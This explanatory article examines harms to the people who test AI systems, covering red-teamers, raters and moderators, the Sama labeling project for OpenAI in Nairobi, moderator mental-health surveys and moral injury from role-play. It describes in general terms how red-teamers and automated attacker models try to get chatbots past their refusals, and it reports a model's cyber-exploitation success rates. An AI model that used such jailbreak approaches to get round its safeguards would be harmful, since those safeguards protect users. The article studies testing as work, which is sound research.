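# Harms to the people who test AI systems, and harms from publishing what they find

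## Who tests AI systems and what the work involves

AI developers test their systems before and after release, and people do much of that work. Some try to make a chatbot produce threats or racist abuse. Others grade its answers for accuracy or measure whether it could help someone break into a computer network. All of them are evaluators, people who test an AI system to learn what it can do or how it behaves. The work can harm evaluators through what they read, what they have to pretend, and sometimes the terms of the job. Publishing a detailed account of a test may also endanger people who had no part in it. Who bears which risk depends on the kind of testing and who pays for it.

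### Four kinds of work

A red-teamer acts as an adversary and tries to make a system produce harmful output. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the term to the U.S. military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in wargames. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer-security teams borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI companies borrowed it from them. The four researchers, all at Microsoft Research, treat red-teaming as a kind of labor, with employers and working conditions, whereas most of the technical literature treats it as a method. They state that the essay draws on no particular empirical study and no internal Microsoft information, so it is more useful for learning what arrangements exist than for judging how common each one is.

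*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red teaming as structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation, but it also reports that the field has not agreed on the scope of such tests or on how to assess them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) found the same disagreement when they interviewed 17 practitioners in China for *Organization Matters*. People at outsourcing firms described their job as simulated hacking, while employees of technology companies talked more about how a system responds and how its users react.

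Raters, also known as annotators or data labelers, are paid to label, rank or grade text, images or model answers, and do not have to attack a system as part of the job. Developers use the results to train a model or to score it.

Content moderators review what users post on a platform, and their work need not involve an AI model. They matter here because researchers have studied them far longer than they have studied red-teamers. Findings about moderators may also apply to AI testers, but only by analogy.

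A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The material involved need not be upsetting to read. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation in which the firm Irregular had OpenAI's model try to find and exploit weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any challenge of the hardest grade. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

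### The people and who pays them

Nearly every company that works on generative AI has some red-team workforce, according to Gillespie and colleagues, though the public knows little about who is in it. In-house teams seem to be small. The teams that Ren and colleagues heard about, some of them at universities, ranged from 4 to 50 members, and most had 10 or fewer. One consisted entirely of part-time interns. On a government project, 6 junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", the side that defends the system. In-house testers are salaried and usually have the security of full employment, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they may not be able to refuse red-teaming requests.

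AI companies bring in outside experts for particular projects. OpenAI enlisted more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in 2024 it listed 65 red-teamers in a late phase of testing for GPT-4o, a model that could speak. Both numbers are old, and each describes a single project. Gillespie and colleagues write that some experts receive no money and work for reputation, job prospects or free use of the model. Specialist firms now do part of this work too. OpenAI reports that it tested Astra in collaboration with one of them, Gray Swan.

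Raters are by far the largest group, and the developers whose models they grade seldom employ them directly. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's March 2026 report for the Dutch non-profit research center SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. Amazon alone appeared to use 18. The true total is probably higher, since Silva relied on public sources, and Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. A business database lists almost 500 companies in the field.

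The intermediaries use two business models. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, Appen and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract workers and sell their labor to the developer. Crowdwork platforms such as Scale AI and Mercor pass tasks to a large pool of remote contractors, who are paid by the task or project. On some platforms, contractors earn nothing for work the client rejects.

Headcounts for raters run to six figures and are unreliable. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on its Mechanical Turk platform. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, while the investment-research firm Sacra estimates that it has about 300,000 contractors. Mercor says that some 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Amazon's and Scale's figures seem to count everyone with an account, and one person can have accounts on several platforms. They also cover all kinds of data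 work, including labeling for self-driving cars, so adding them up would not give the number of AI testers. Mercor's figure is more useful because it counts people who work in a given week, but it covers only one company.

The developer pays the intermediary, which pays the worker and signs the contract. Sacra estimates that 60 to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend reaches its contractors. Silva reports that a single client sometimes supplies between 14 and 48% of an intermediary's revenue, which gives that client strong influence over prices and deadlines. Workers can also lose their jobs abruptly when a client leaves. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that Sama made more than 1,000 people in Nairobi redundant in April 2026 after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement there. Some of them had been training Meta's AI products on Meta's own software,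 but Meta said that Sama was their employer.

This arrangement also exists in rich countries. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and its partners surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, interviewed 15, and found the same networks of contractors and many of the same complaints. The sample is small, and a union has an interest in that finding. But AFP (2025) also reported that most labelers work freelance or on short contracts. It added that GlobalLogic, a subcontractor on Google's Gemini model, had dismissed almost 250 people in the United States that September after several complained about pay discrepancies.

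The remaining testers are volunteers. More than 2,000 of them attacked large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts published testing exercises into those with under 100 participants, those with hundreds and those with 1,000 or more. Some of these exercises used crowdworkers, and others used specialists in a subject such as medicine or law.

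### One red-team task and one rating task

A red-teamer testing a chatbot begins by taking on a persona. Gillespie and colleagues mention harassers, sex traffickers, racists and terrorists, but also harmless users whom a bad answer could hurt, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. To play a member of a hateful group well, the tester may first have to study how its members behave. The tester then plans how this person would try to get past the model's safeguards and tries the approach in conversation. After reading the reply, the tester judges how harmful it is, records it, and starts again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this cycle "interactional labor" because the tester plays a harmful role and produces the disturbing material together with the model.

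Each stage of the work can harm testers differently. Adopting a persona means thinking from inside a view they may detest. The reply may be vile, and writing it up means rereading it closely. Repeated exposure adds to the harm, and skilled red-teamers are exposed to more because they keep finding harmful output. Not all of the work is like this. One man whom Ren and colleagues interviewed received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them.

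A rating task is shorter and more constrained. The rater opens a prompt and the model's answer, checks the answer against the client's instructions, grades it for quality and accuracy, submits the grade and moves on to the next item. Raters don't choose what they see, so one answer may be computer code and the next a description of abuse. Tasks may also be timed. A contractor told the news site bianet that her client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Under those terms, raters lose money if they stop to recover from a disturbing item.

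The same person often does several of these jobs. An attack is of little use until someone has judged the result, so employers tend to give both tasks to one worker. In an early Anthropic project, several hundred untrained crowdworkers provoked the company's chatbot into bad behavior and also assessed its replies. Red-teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues spent long hours labeling examples of harmful content for automated filters. Silva reports that the data workers supplied by the intermediaries now also check finished chatbots for harmful answers. Low and unsteady income also leads some workers to combine jobs. Koebler (2026), in *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'*, describes a Kenyan who annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then began a second job as the human behind AI sex bots. A study that recruits "red-teamers" or "raters" may therefore include injuries caused by other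 kinds of work.

### What machines do and what people still do

Software now carries out much of the attack in tests of AI systems. For its tests of Astra, OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Other automated attackers held longer conversations and changed tactics in response to Astra's answers. OpenAI also simulated users in mental distress. But it still drew test requests from human red-teaming and real use, and ran internal and external jailbreak testing alongside the automated rounds.

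Smaller teams may be well behind. Of 15 red-teamers who discussed automated tools with Ren and colleagues, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on them. They complained that the tools were inaccurate and fit their needs badly, and one said some content still needed manual review because judging it took human thought. Another had used ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation into many versions, which saved labor but did not replace the tester. The study covered a few people in one country and appeared almost a year before Astra, so it does not show that today's tools would fail these testers. It does show that a method used at a leading laboratory may not have reached everyone else.

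Replacing some human testers with software would not necessarily make the work safer for those who remain. If software settles the easy cases, people could be left with the most ambiguous or the most extreme ones. Gillespie and colleagues add that automation may make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from their welfare. These are predictions, and a company could instead use automation to reduce each tester's exposure to harmful material.

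### Five kinds of harm

Red-teamers and raters, like content moderators, can be harmed by exposure to disturbing material. It can lead to secondary traumatic stress, which is trauma symptoms that come from other people's trauma rather than one's own experiences. Raters have sued over this harm. According to bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included psychological harm from evaluating disturbing content. The settlement does not prove that the work caused this harm.

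Helping to produce harmful material is a problem mainly for red-teamers, since moderators review what other people made. The concern is that it may cause moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's own morals. The evidence for this harm is thinner than for harm from exposure, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited.

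Loss of control over work and data affects platform contractors most, because their projects can end without notice and the platform may record their screens. This harm does not depend on the content being tested, so it can affect even someone who grades only mathematics.

Employees and independent testers face different legal risks. An employee who speaks publicly about a problem may breach a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids discussion of the work. An independent tester who probes a company's system without permission risks losing access or being sued.

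Unlike the other harms, harm to outsiders can occur without the tester being hurt. It arises when a report of a dangerous capability gives a reader the means to use it, so the risk depends on how much detail the report includes. A would-be attacker could learn from Irregular's success rates that Astra is good at finding flaws, but he would learn much more from a working method for exploiting one of them.

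## Harm from reading and viewing disturbing material

A rater who reads descriptions of torture all week and then cannot sleep might have any of several conditions. Secondary traumatic stress is caused by other people's trauma and looks much like post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with it have intrusive memories, stay tense and keep watching for danger. Spence and colleagues (2024) note in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* that researchers use the term loosely and often treat it as the same thing as vicarious trauma, which also changes how people see themselves and the world. Burnout is exhaustion and detachment after long strain at work, and it can affect people who never see disturbing material, such as someone who labels street signs for twelve hours a day. Psychological distress is a broader term. Questionnaires for it add up answers about anxiety,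 depression, physical problems and daily functioning, so a high score does not identify a cause.

A PTSD diagnosis under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual of mental disorders, requires a qualifying traumatic exposure, known as Criterion A, as well as symptoms. Repeated or extreme exposure to the "aversive details" of traumatic events qualifies, as when a police officer keeps encountering the details of child abuse. But exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is work-related, as Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) explain in *I've Seen Enough*. Watching execution videos can therefore meet Criterion A for a paid moderator, but not for someone who watches them outside work.

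The rule does not clearly cover some AI testers. A volunteer at a public red-teaming event may not count as working. Criterion A also refers to the details of traumatic events, and a murder described by a chatbot may never have happened. A rater could have the same nightmares after reading about an invented murder as after reading about a real one, but might find it harder to get a diagnosis.

People can learn fear by seeing harm come to others, and Gauthier and colleagues use this process to explain how moderators develop symptoms. This learning can be useful, such as when it teaches someone to avoid a dangerous intersection. It leads to lasting illness less often than a direct physical threat does, and only about 4% of all people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD. But moderators can face hundreds or thousands of items a day, more than most other witnesses do.

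### OpenAI's labeling project in Nairobi

The best-known case among AI raters began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending text to the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the case, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on anonymous interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI wanted labeled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a detector, which it later built into ChatGPT. It sent tens of thousands of passages, most of them apparently from the internet. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail. Around three dozen people did the work under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, with separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

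Three workers said that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have nearly eight minutes for each passage at 70 a shift, and about two minutes at 250. Even at Sama's figure, a worker would read at least about 7,000 words of such material a day.

Perrigo found that workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Sama said they could earn $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the top of that range. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. The most junior labelers, who made up most of the three teams, had a basic salary of about $170 a month and received roughly $70 more, about two-fifths of their basic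 pay, because the material was explicit. A labeler who asked to leave the project stood to lose that bonus.

All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage, and said that after a week of reading similar text, he was disturbed by Friday by the images in his head. Intrusive symptoms such as recurring visions are characteristic of secondary traumatic stress, but none of the four accounts includes a clinical assessment.

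Sama's workers were entitled to see "wellness" counselors. The four said that the sessions did not help and were rare because of pressure to produce more. Two said they could attend only group sessions. Sama called this incorrect and said that licensed therapists were available at any time, both individually and in groups. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health care. It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, let workers refuse any task without penalty and limited their exposure to explicit content.

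The project ended eight months early, and Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022. In February, Sama had begun a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered a sample of 1,400. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never intended to collect such images and had not opened them. Sama said that its East African team had raised concerns, and that it then stopped the pilot and gave notice on all its other OpenAI projects. But managers told workers that the decision was connected to a TIME article that month about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labelers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when Sama told them it no longer wanted to expose them to such content, they answered that the work was how they provided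 for their families.

In 2023 some of the former workers petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate OpenAI and Sama. They said that their pay had been too low and that the work had left them with PTSD, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. They also asked parliament to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and to recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. OpenAI acknowledged to ITWeb Africa that this was "challenging work". Sama responded that it had not completed its pilot project with OpenAI and had left content moderation in March 2023, according to The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*. Its labelers had nonetheless worked on OpenAI's text for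 about four months.

It is unclear whether parliament ever acted on the petition. A related case, in which 187 former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and Sama over traumatic material and working conditions, has moved slowly. In April 2026 a Kenyan labor court sided with the moderators on a procedural matter, according to allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*. The court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination but had not yet set a hearing date. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. Former workers who win a claim against Sama may therefore be able to collect little.

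The documents make the contracts and the pay fairly certain. The evidence of the injuries comes from the accounts of four people out of about three dozen, and later from petitioners seeking redress. Those four may have been worse affected than their colleagues. Colleagues in a similar state may also have kept quiet, since the four who did talk feared for their livelihoods. The case therefore cannot provide a rate of injury.

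### Accounts from other workers

More recent complaints are similar, though not all concern the same injury. Data labelers in Kenya view horrific content for many hours at a stretch with few mental-health resources, according to Koebler's report for 404 Media, and a labelers' association there is organizing for better care and pay. One critic of the labeling platforms told AFP that working days of up to 20 hours cause anxiety, depression, and back and eye problems. That is closer to burnout than to secondary traumatic stress, and filtering out every violent image would not cure it.

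The available accounts from India come from content moderators, so they apply to raters only by analogy. Moderators in Hyderabad, who earned less than £8 a day, told the Guardian in 2023 that reviewing sexual and violent images strained their mental health. Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions*, which summarizes the article, reports their complaint that the company's wellness coaches did little except move them to a less sensitive queue until they felt better. A temporary move may bring relief, but the worker returns to the same material once the symptoms ease.

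### What surveys of moderators found

Interviews can show that some workers suffer, but estimating how many requires a survey. Only a few recent studies have tried to measure moderators' wellbeing, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) finds little agreement on what they should measure. Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. Two researchers then surveyed staff at one company that provides moderation for the entertainment industry, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content*. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed contractors in several countries and interviewed a small group in Seattle.

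| Survey | Moderators | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188, mostly women and mostly in Europe | Distress, by questionnaire | 34.6% moderate to severe |
| Middlesex University | 160 at one company | Distress | Just over 25% moderate to severe |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166, recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | PTSD and depression, by questionnaire | 25.9% above the PTSD cutoff, 48.5% above the depression cutoff |
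| Gauthier and colleagues, Seattle | 19 | PTSD, by questionnaire and by interview | 26.3% above the questionnaire cutoff, 5.3% diagnosed by interview |

Spence and colleagues found that few of the moderators they surveyed were doing well. On a ten-item distress scale, 6.9% scored in the healthy range and 53% scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups. On a separate wellbeing scale, 27.4% scored low and 7.7% scored high, compared with about 15% each in the general population.

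In this survey, 34.6% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. Pendse and colleagues mistakenly cite the figure as 93.1%, which is the share of moderators outside the healthy range. That share includes the roughly 40% of the sample who had some symptoms but did not pass the clinical threshold.

Diagnoses of PTSD depend heavily on the method. In Seattle, 5 of the 19 moderators reached the questionnaire's cutoff for probable PTSD. When trained interviewers assessed the same people, only one met the criteria for a current diagnosis. The 26% figures from both of Gauthier's samples are therefore better read as the share of moderators who report many symptoms than as the share who have PTSD. The study also reports a rate of 47.8% for the international sample, but only among the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

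The Seattle study is especially relevant to AI because its comparison group was 26 data labelers and technology-support workers, none of whom expected to see distressing content. The two groups did not differ significantly on questionnaires for PTSD or depression, but interviews showed differences between them. Three moderators and no comparison workers had a current mood disorder, and 11 of the 19 moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with 7 of the 26 comparison workers. The comparison workers were more likely to drink at hazardous levels.

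These contrasts are weaker than they appear. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that ratio is based on three people. The interviewers rated PTSD symptoms only in workers with a qualifying exposure, which included all 19 moderators but only one person in the comparison group. That rule made a large gap in average PTSD severity almost inevitable. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed on depression.

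Nobody in either of Gauthier's samples was assessed before taking the job, and some of the data came from the later phases of the COVID-19 pandemic. Past depression might have come before the moderation work, or even made a remote job more attractive. Still, several surveys with different participants and questionnaires all found a substantial minority of moderators in poor mental health, which would be surprising if the work were harmless.

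### From moderators to raters

Sama's labelers for OpenAI read text, whereas much of what moderators review is images and video. None of these surveys compared the effects of text and video. The nearest evidence is a laboratory experiment described by Pendse and colleagues. Volunteers gave a virtual learner electric shocks that they knew were simulated. Those who communicated with her only by text still showed physical signs of stress, but weaker ones than those who could see and hear her. The experiment measured stress during the session, not lasting illness. The volunteers were also inflicting the pain, so their position was closer to a red-teamer's than to a rater's, which raises the separate problem of moral injury.

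A moderator may recognize an execution video within a second or two, but a text labeler often has to read a story to the end to classify it. One Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a fictional rape scene still counted as sexual violence if the victim's consent later became ambiguous, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply. Readers also form their own mental images. In Gauthier's international sample, people who tended to think in mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms, although the Seattle sample did not show the same link. Text is probably less harmful per item than video, but there is no good basis for treating it as safe, and raters who grade generated images would not have the lower risk that text probably carries.

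Two studies of content moderators differ on whether more exposure to disturbing material is linked to more harm, but they compared different ranges of exposure. Spence and colleagues found more distress and more secondary trauma among moderators who saw distressing content every day than among those who saw it less than once a month. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between daily hours of such content and either PTSD or depression among moderators who typically spent around four hours a day or less on it, most often two or three. Going from almost none to some every day could matter a great deal even if a third hour adds little to the second.

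Gauthier's result is therefore little reason to think that a job like the one at Sama is safe, since a person there might read abusive text for most of a nine-hour shift. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that employers' limits on exposure narrowed the range of hours, and that a stronger relationship could appear at longer hours. A rater who grades computer code all day and sees one violent answer a week has much less exposure, and applying moderators' rates to that person would probably exaggerate the risk.

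When Spence and colleagues accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback on the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that a good workplace softens the effect of the content. That may be right, but their analysis treated support and exposure as separate influences and did not test whether the same exposure does less damage to people with more support. Another possible explanation is that the moderators with the heaviest exposure tended to have the worst workplaces. The Gauthier study also found, in both samples, that moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture had more severe depression. Many raters work alone, for a platform that may never tell them what their labels were for. If support does protect people, these raters have less protection than the moderators in the surveys.

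Spence's and Gauthier's samples also leave out anyone who quit after a bad first month or because of PTSD, which would make the work look safer than it is. Gauthier's samples included only current workers with at least three months in the job. Participants in the Spence survey had been moderators for more than four years on average, and those with long service were no more distressed than newcomers. People may adapt to the work, or, as Spence and colleagues point out, those who remain may be the ones who could bear it. On the other hand, an open invitation to a survey about mental health may appeal most to people who are struggling, which would make the work look more harmful than it is.

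Turnover probably hides more harm among raters. OpenAI's text project at Sama lasted about four months, and platform contractors can lose a project overnight. Short jobs limit how much any one person reads, but they also mean that workers move on before researchers can find them. The evidence also has a geographic gap. Spence's survey reached so few moderators in Africa that the researchers left them out of the analysis, and Gauthier's international study did not recruit there, although some of the most serious complaints from AI raters come from Kenya.

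Surveys of moderators give employers enough reason to treat abusive material as a hazard for any rater who handles it daily, but they do not justify quoting 26%, or any other figure, as the rate of PTSD among raters. To find that rate, researchers would have to assess raters before their first shift, record how much disturbing material each one handled and in what form, and follow up with those who quit.

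## Harm from playing the attacker

A red-teamer may have spent an hour coaxing a model into describing a murder that a rater would only have to read about. Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Brenda Leong, a partner at the firm Luminos.Law, have both done red-teaming and described it in a January 2024 Boston Globe article, "Getting AI ready for the real world takes a terrible human toll". In a passage that Pendse and colleagues quote, they write that they expect to remember one image, a dead face held up by the hair, for far too long. A content moderator could suffer the same harm from exposure. But Selinger and Leong also proposed a motto for red teams, which Gillespie and colleagues repeat: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A tester who believes this may start to wonder what kind of person is good at the job. When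 WBUR (2024) interviewed the pair, it reported that some red-teamers were calling for more support.

Doubt of this kind can grow into moral injury, a concept that Pendse and colleagues take from the psychologist Brett Litz and his co-authors. Moral injury involves guilt and shame, and a tester could have it without secondary traumatic stress, or the reverse. For example, he might sleep well but dislike what he has turned out to be good at, or lose sleep over an image but still be proud of his work.

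### The argument for a separate risk

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can injure people in ways that content moderation does not. They did not study red-teamers themselves. They reason from research on other occupations and from earlier reports about red-teamers, and their case has three premises:

1. Red-teamers help to produce harmful material and do not merely see it.
2. Taking an active part in harm injures people more than watching it does.
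3. This holds even when people know that the victim is simulated.

If all three are true, red-teaming carries a risk beyond that of reading what the model writes. Their term "interactional labor" distinguishes red-teaming from moderation, which is mostly observing.

Some red-teamers produce harmful material themselves. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed a worker who read white supremacist blogs, learned how people there used language, and took that knowledge back to the team. The worker described having to generate "the worst of the worst of the Internet" as well as test and sift through it.

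Other red-teamers write much less. Two of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed fed prepared lists of prompts into a model and judged the responses. One of them liked the list because it was reassuring not to have come up with the prompts. The prompts were presumably just as unpleasant either way, so this is slight evidence that authorship matters to testers. It also suggests that the argument applies most strongly to people who invent their own attacks, and hardly at all to those who only grade the results.

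### Soldiers, slaughterhouse workers and undercover police

Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on research about combat for the claim that taking part is worse than watching. Several studies found that U.S. veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after the researchers accounted for demographics and for how much violence each veteran had been exposed to. This is the right kind of comparison because it is meant to separate the effects of what people did from the effects of what they saw.

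Evidence about soldiers who kill is a weak guide to red-teaming. These soldiers have ended a life, while a red-teamer who gets a racist rant out of a chatbot has hurt nobody, and the developer may use the rant to keep the next user from getting one. Soldiers who kill have often also been in danger of being killed, and statistical controls may not fully remove the effect of that fear.

Pendse and colleagues also cite slaughterhouse workers, who have higher rates of depression and anxiety as well as intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. Slaughterhouse work is closer to red-teaming in that it is repetitive, paid and legal, but the animals really die. Pendse and colleagues also don't describe any comparison between workers who kill and colleagues who only watch, so some of the distress could come from other features of the job.

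The definition of moral injury also covers people who witness wrongdoing or fail to prevent it, so content moderators can have it too, and Pendse and colleagues list it among moderators' problems. Any difference between red-teamers and moderators would therefore be in how often or how badly they are affected, and a few accounts from red-teamers cannot establish that.

The definition also requires an act that violates the person's own morals. Whether typing a cruel prompt does so depends on the tester. One may see it as no worse than a locksmith picking a lock, while another may feel that some sentences should not be written for any purpose. Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teamers to undercover police officers, who regularly break rules for a good cause and can lose their sense of who they are. This comparison seems better than the one with soldiers, because red-teamers and undercover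 officers both pretend in order to protect people. But undercover officers deal with real criminals and may commit real crimes.

A direct test would be fairly simple. One person would attack a chatbot, another would read the transcript, and researchers would compare their guilt and distress. Because both would have seen the same material, any consistent difference would come from carrying out the attack. None of the studies of red-teamers discussed here made this comparison.

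### Electric shocks for a virtual stranger

Better evidence supports the idea that pretend harm can distress the person who inflicts it. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The stranger was an accomplice and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. In one version, 26 of the 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts, and almost all the volunteers showed signs of distress.

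Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, ran the virtual version already mentioned, with a computer-generated woman as the stranger. They were less interested in obedience than in whether people would react as if she were real while knowing she was not. They recruited 34 staff and students at University College London. Each participant sat in a room-sized virtual-reality display, at a desk with a shock machine, and read out 32 sets of words. The woman gave 20 wrong answers. After each one, the participant was supposed to turn up the voltage and press a button, which made an electric buzz.

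Twenty-three participants saw and heard the woman throughout. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward at the next-to-last shock. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds at the start and then received her answers only as text, and she never protested.

| Measure | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
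| Stopped early or wanted to | 12 | 1 |
| Median wait before declaring her first silence near the end "incorrect" | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average heart rate at rest, early in the test and late in the test | 70, 74 and 78 beats a minute | 78, 82 and 79 beats a minute |

People who could see and hear the woman were clearly under stress. Their heart rates kept rising, and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating, was higher around the shocks than in the text group. Some tried to help her by emphasizing the correct answer as they read. When she fell silent near the end, eight of them read the question again, although their instructions were to treat silence as a mistake. Some said afterwards that they had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

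Five of the 12 who wanted to stop said they knew Milgram's study well, and that knowledge may have influenced them. A statistical check found no significant effect, but with so few people it could easily have missed one. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that knowing a victim is unreal does not fully protect the person who hurts her.

The text-only group is the better guide to most chatbot testing, and the evidence of stress in that group is weaker than Pendse and colleagues' summary suggests. Participants' heart rates rose at the start, and their skin conductance changed around the times they gave shocks. But Slater and colleagues found no significant change in heart rate around the shocks, and by the end the average heart rate was within about one beat per minute of its resting level. Participants also reported no significant increase in bodily signs of anxiety such as trembling.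 Some of their arousal may have come from starting an unfamiliar task or hearing the buzz.

It is also unclear whether text made the difference. The text-only participants could not see the woman, but they also never received a complaint from her. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened if she had protested in writing. When a tester plays an abuser and a chatbot plays the victim, the chatbot may plead with him in writing for as long as he continues. In many other tests, the conversation contains no victim. A tester who asks for instructions to make a bomb is treating the model as an accomplice, and the experiment has little bearing on how that feels.

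Everyone in the experiment gave shocks, so it cannot show that acting is worse than watching. Slater and colleagues argue that the long waits set the experiment apart from watching a violent film, because participants behaved as though their choices affected the woman. That shows they felt involved, but not that involvement harmed them more than a film would have.

Pendse and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that harming virtual characters can cause "extended states of distress". But the shocks took place over about ten minutes, and the experimenters took care that any distress would pass. A red-teamer might repeat such an encounter hundreds of times. Repetition could make the distress build up or get the tester used to it, and a single session can't show which.

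### When a role carries over into life

Evidence from actors suggests that playing a role can harm people even when it doesn't make them feel guilty. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer so that medical trainees could practice on them. Some began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Other actors confused a character's thoughts with their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas, and a few acted out parts of a role during psychosis. The researcher Mark Seton coined the term "postdramatic stress" for such effects.

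For the people who played patients, the line between the self and the role blurred. Moral injury cannot explain this, because pretending to have cancer is not immoral. A red-teamer could have both problems, moral injury and a blurred sense of self, but they would call for different remedies. Someone who feels guilty may need to be convinced that the work was justified, while someone who catches himself thinking in a harasser's phrases may need a de-roling routine to help him leave the role behind.

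These cases show that role-play can affect people deeply, but not how often it does. They also come from stage and medical acting, where performers use their voice and body and may stay with one character for a long time. A chatbot tester types, and may play a racist and a worried parent on the same day. But a red-teamer has to make up the racist's lines, whereas an actor usually speaks lines that someone else wrote.

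People may change in this way without playing a role. Pendse and colleagues note that some content moderators have adopted fringe views from the material they reviewed. If reading alone can do that, a red-teamer who picks up a persona's opinions may have been influenced as much by researching the persona as by playing it.

### What red-teamers report

Later papers cite AURA ("amplifying understanding, resilience, and awareness") more often than any other study as evidence that red-teaming causes moral injury. Between June and August 2023, Zhang and colleagues, from the University of Minnesota and Microsoft Research, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. They later discussed the results with 14 people in two workshops. They recruited through technology companies, outsourcing firms and personal referrals, so the participants are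 not a random sample.

Few of the participants were red-teamers. Only nine people in the survey did any red-teaming, and four of those did nothing else. Of the 22 people interviewed, seven did some red-teaming and one did only that. Only one workshop participant, a volunteer, identified as an AI tester.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the work had lasting effects, including moral injury, poorer sleep, intrusive thoughts and a heightened sense of danger. They trace moral injury both to viewing material that conflicted with a worker's values and to the adversarial side of red-teaming. They also found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made it produce. This finding is the most direct support for the idea that playing the attacker is a separate risk, since a moderator has no comparable reason to feel bad about success.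 But it comes from interviews and written comments, and they do not report how many people felt this way.

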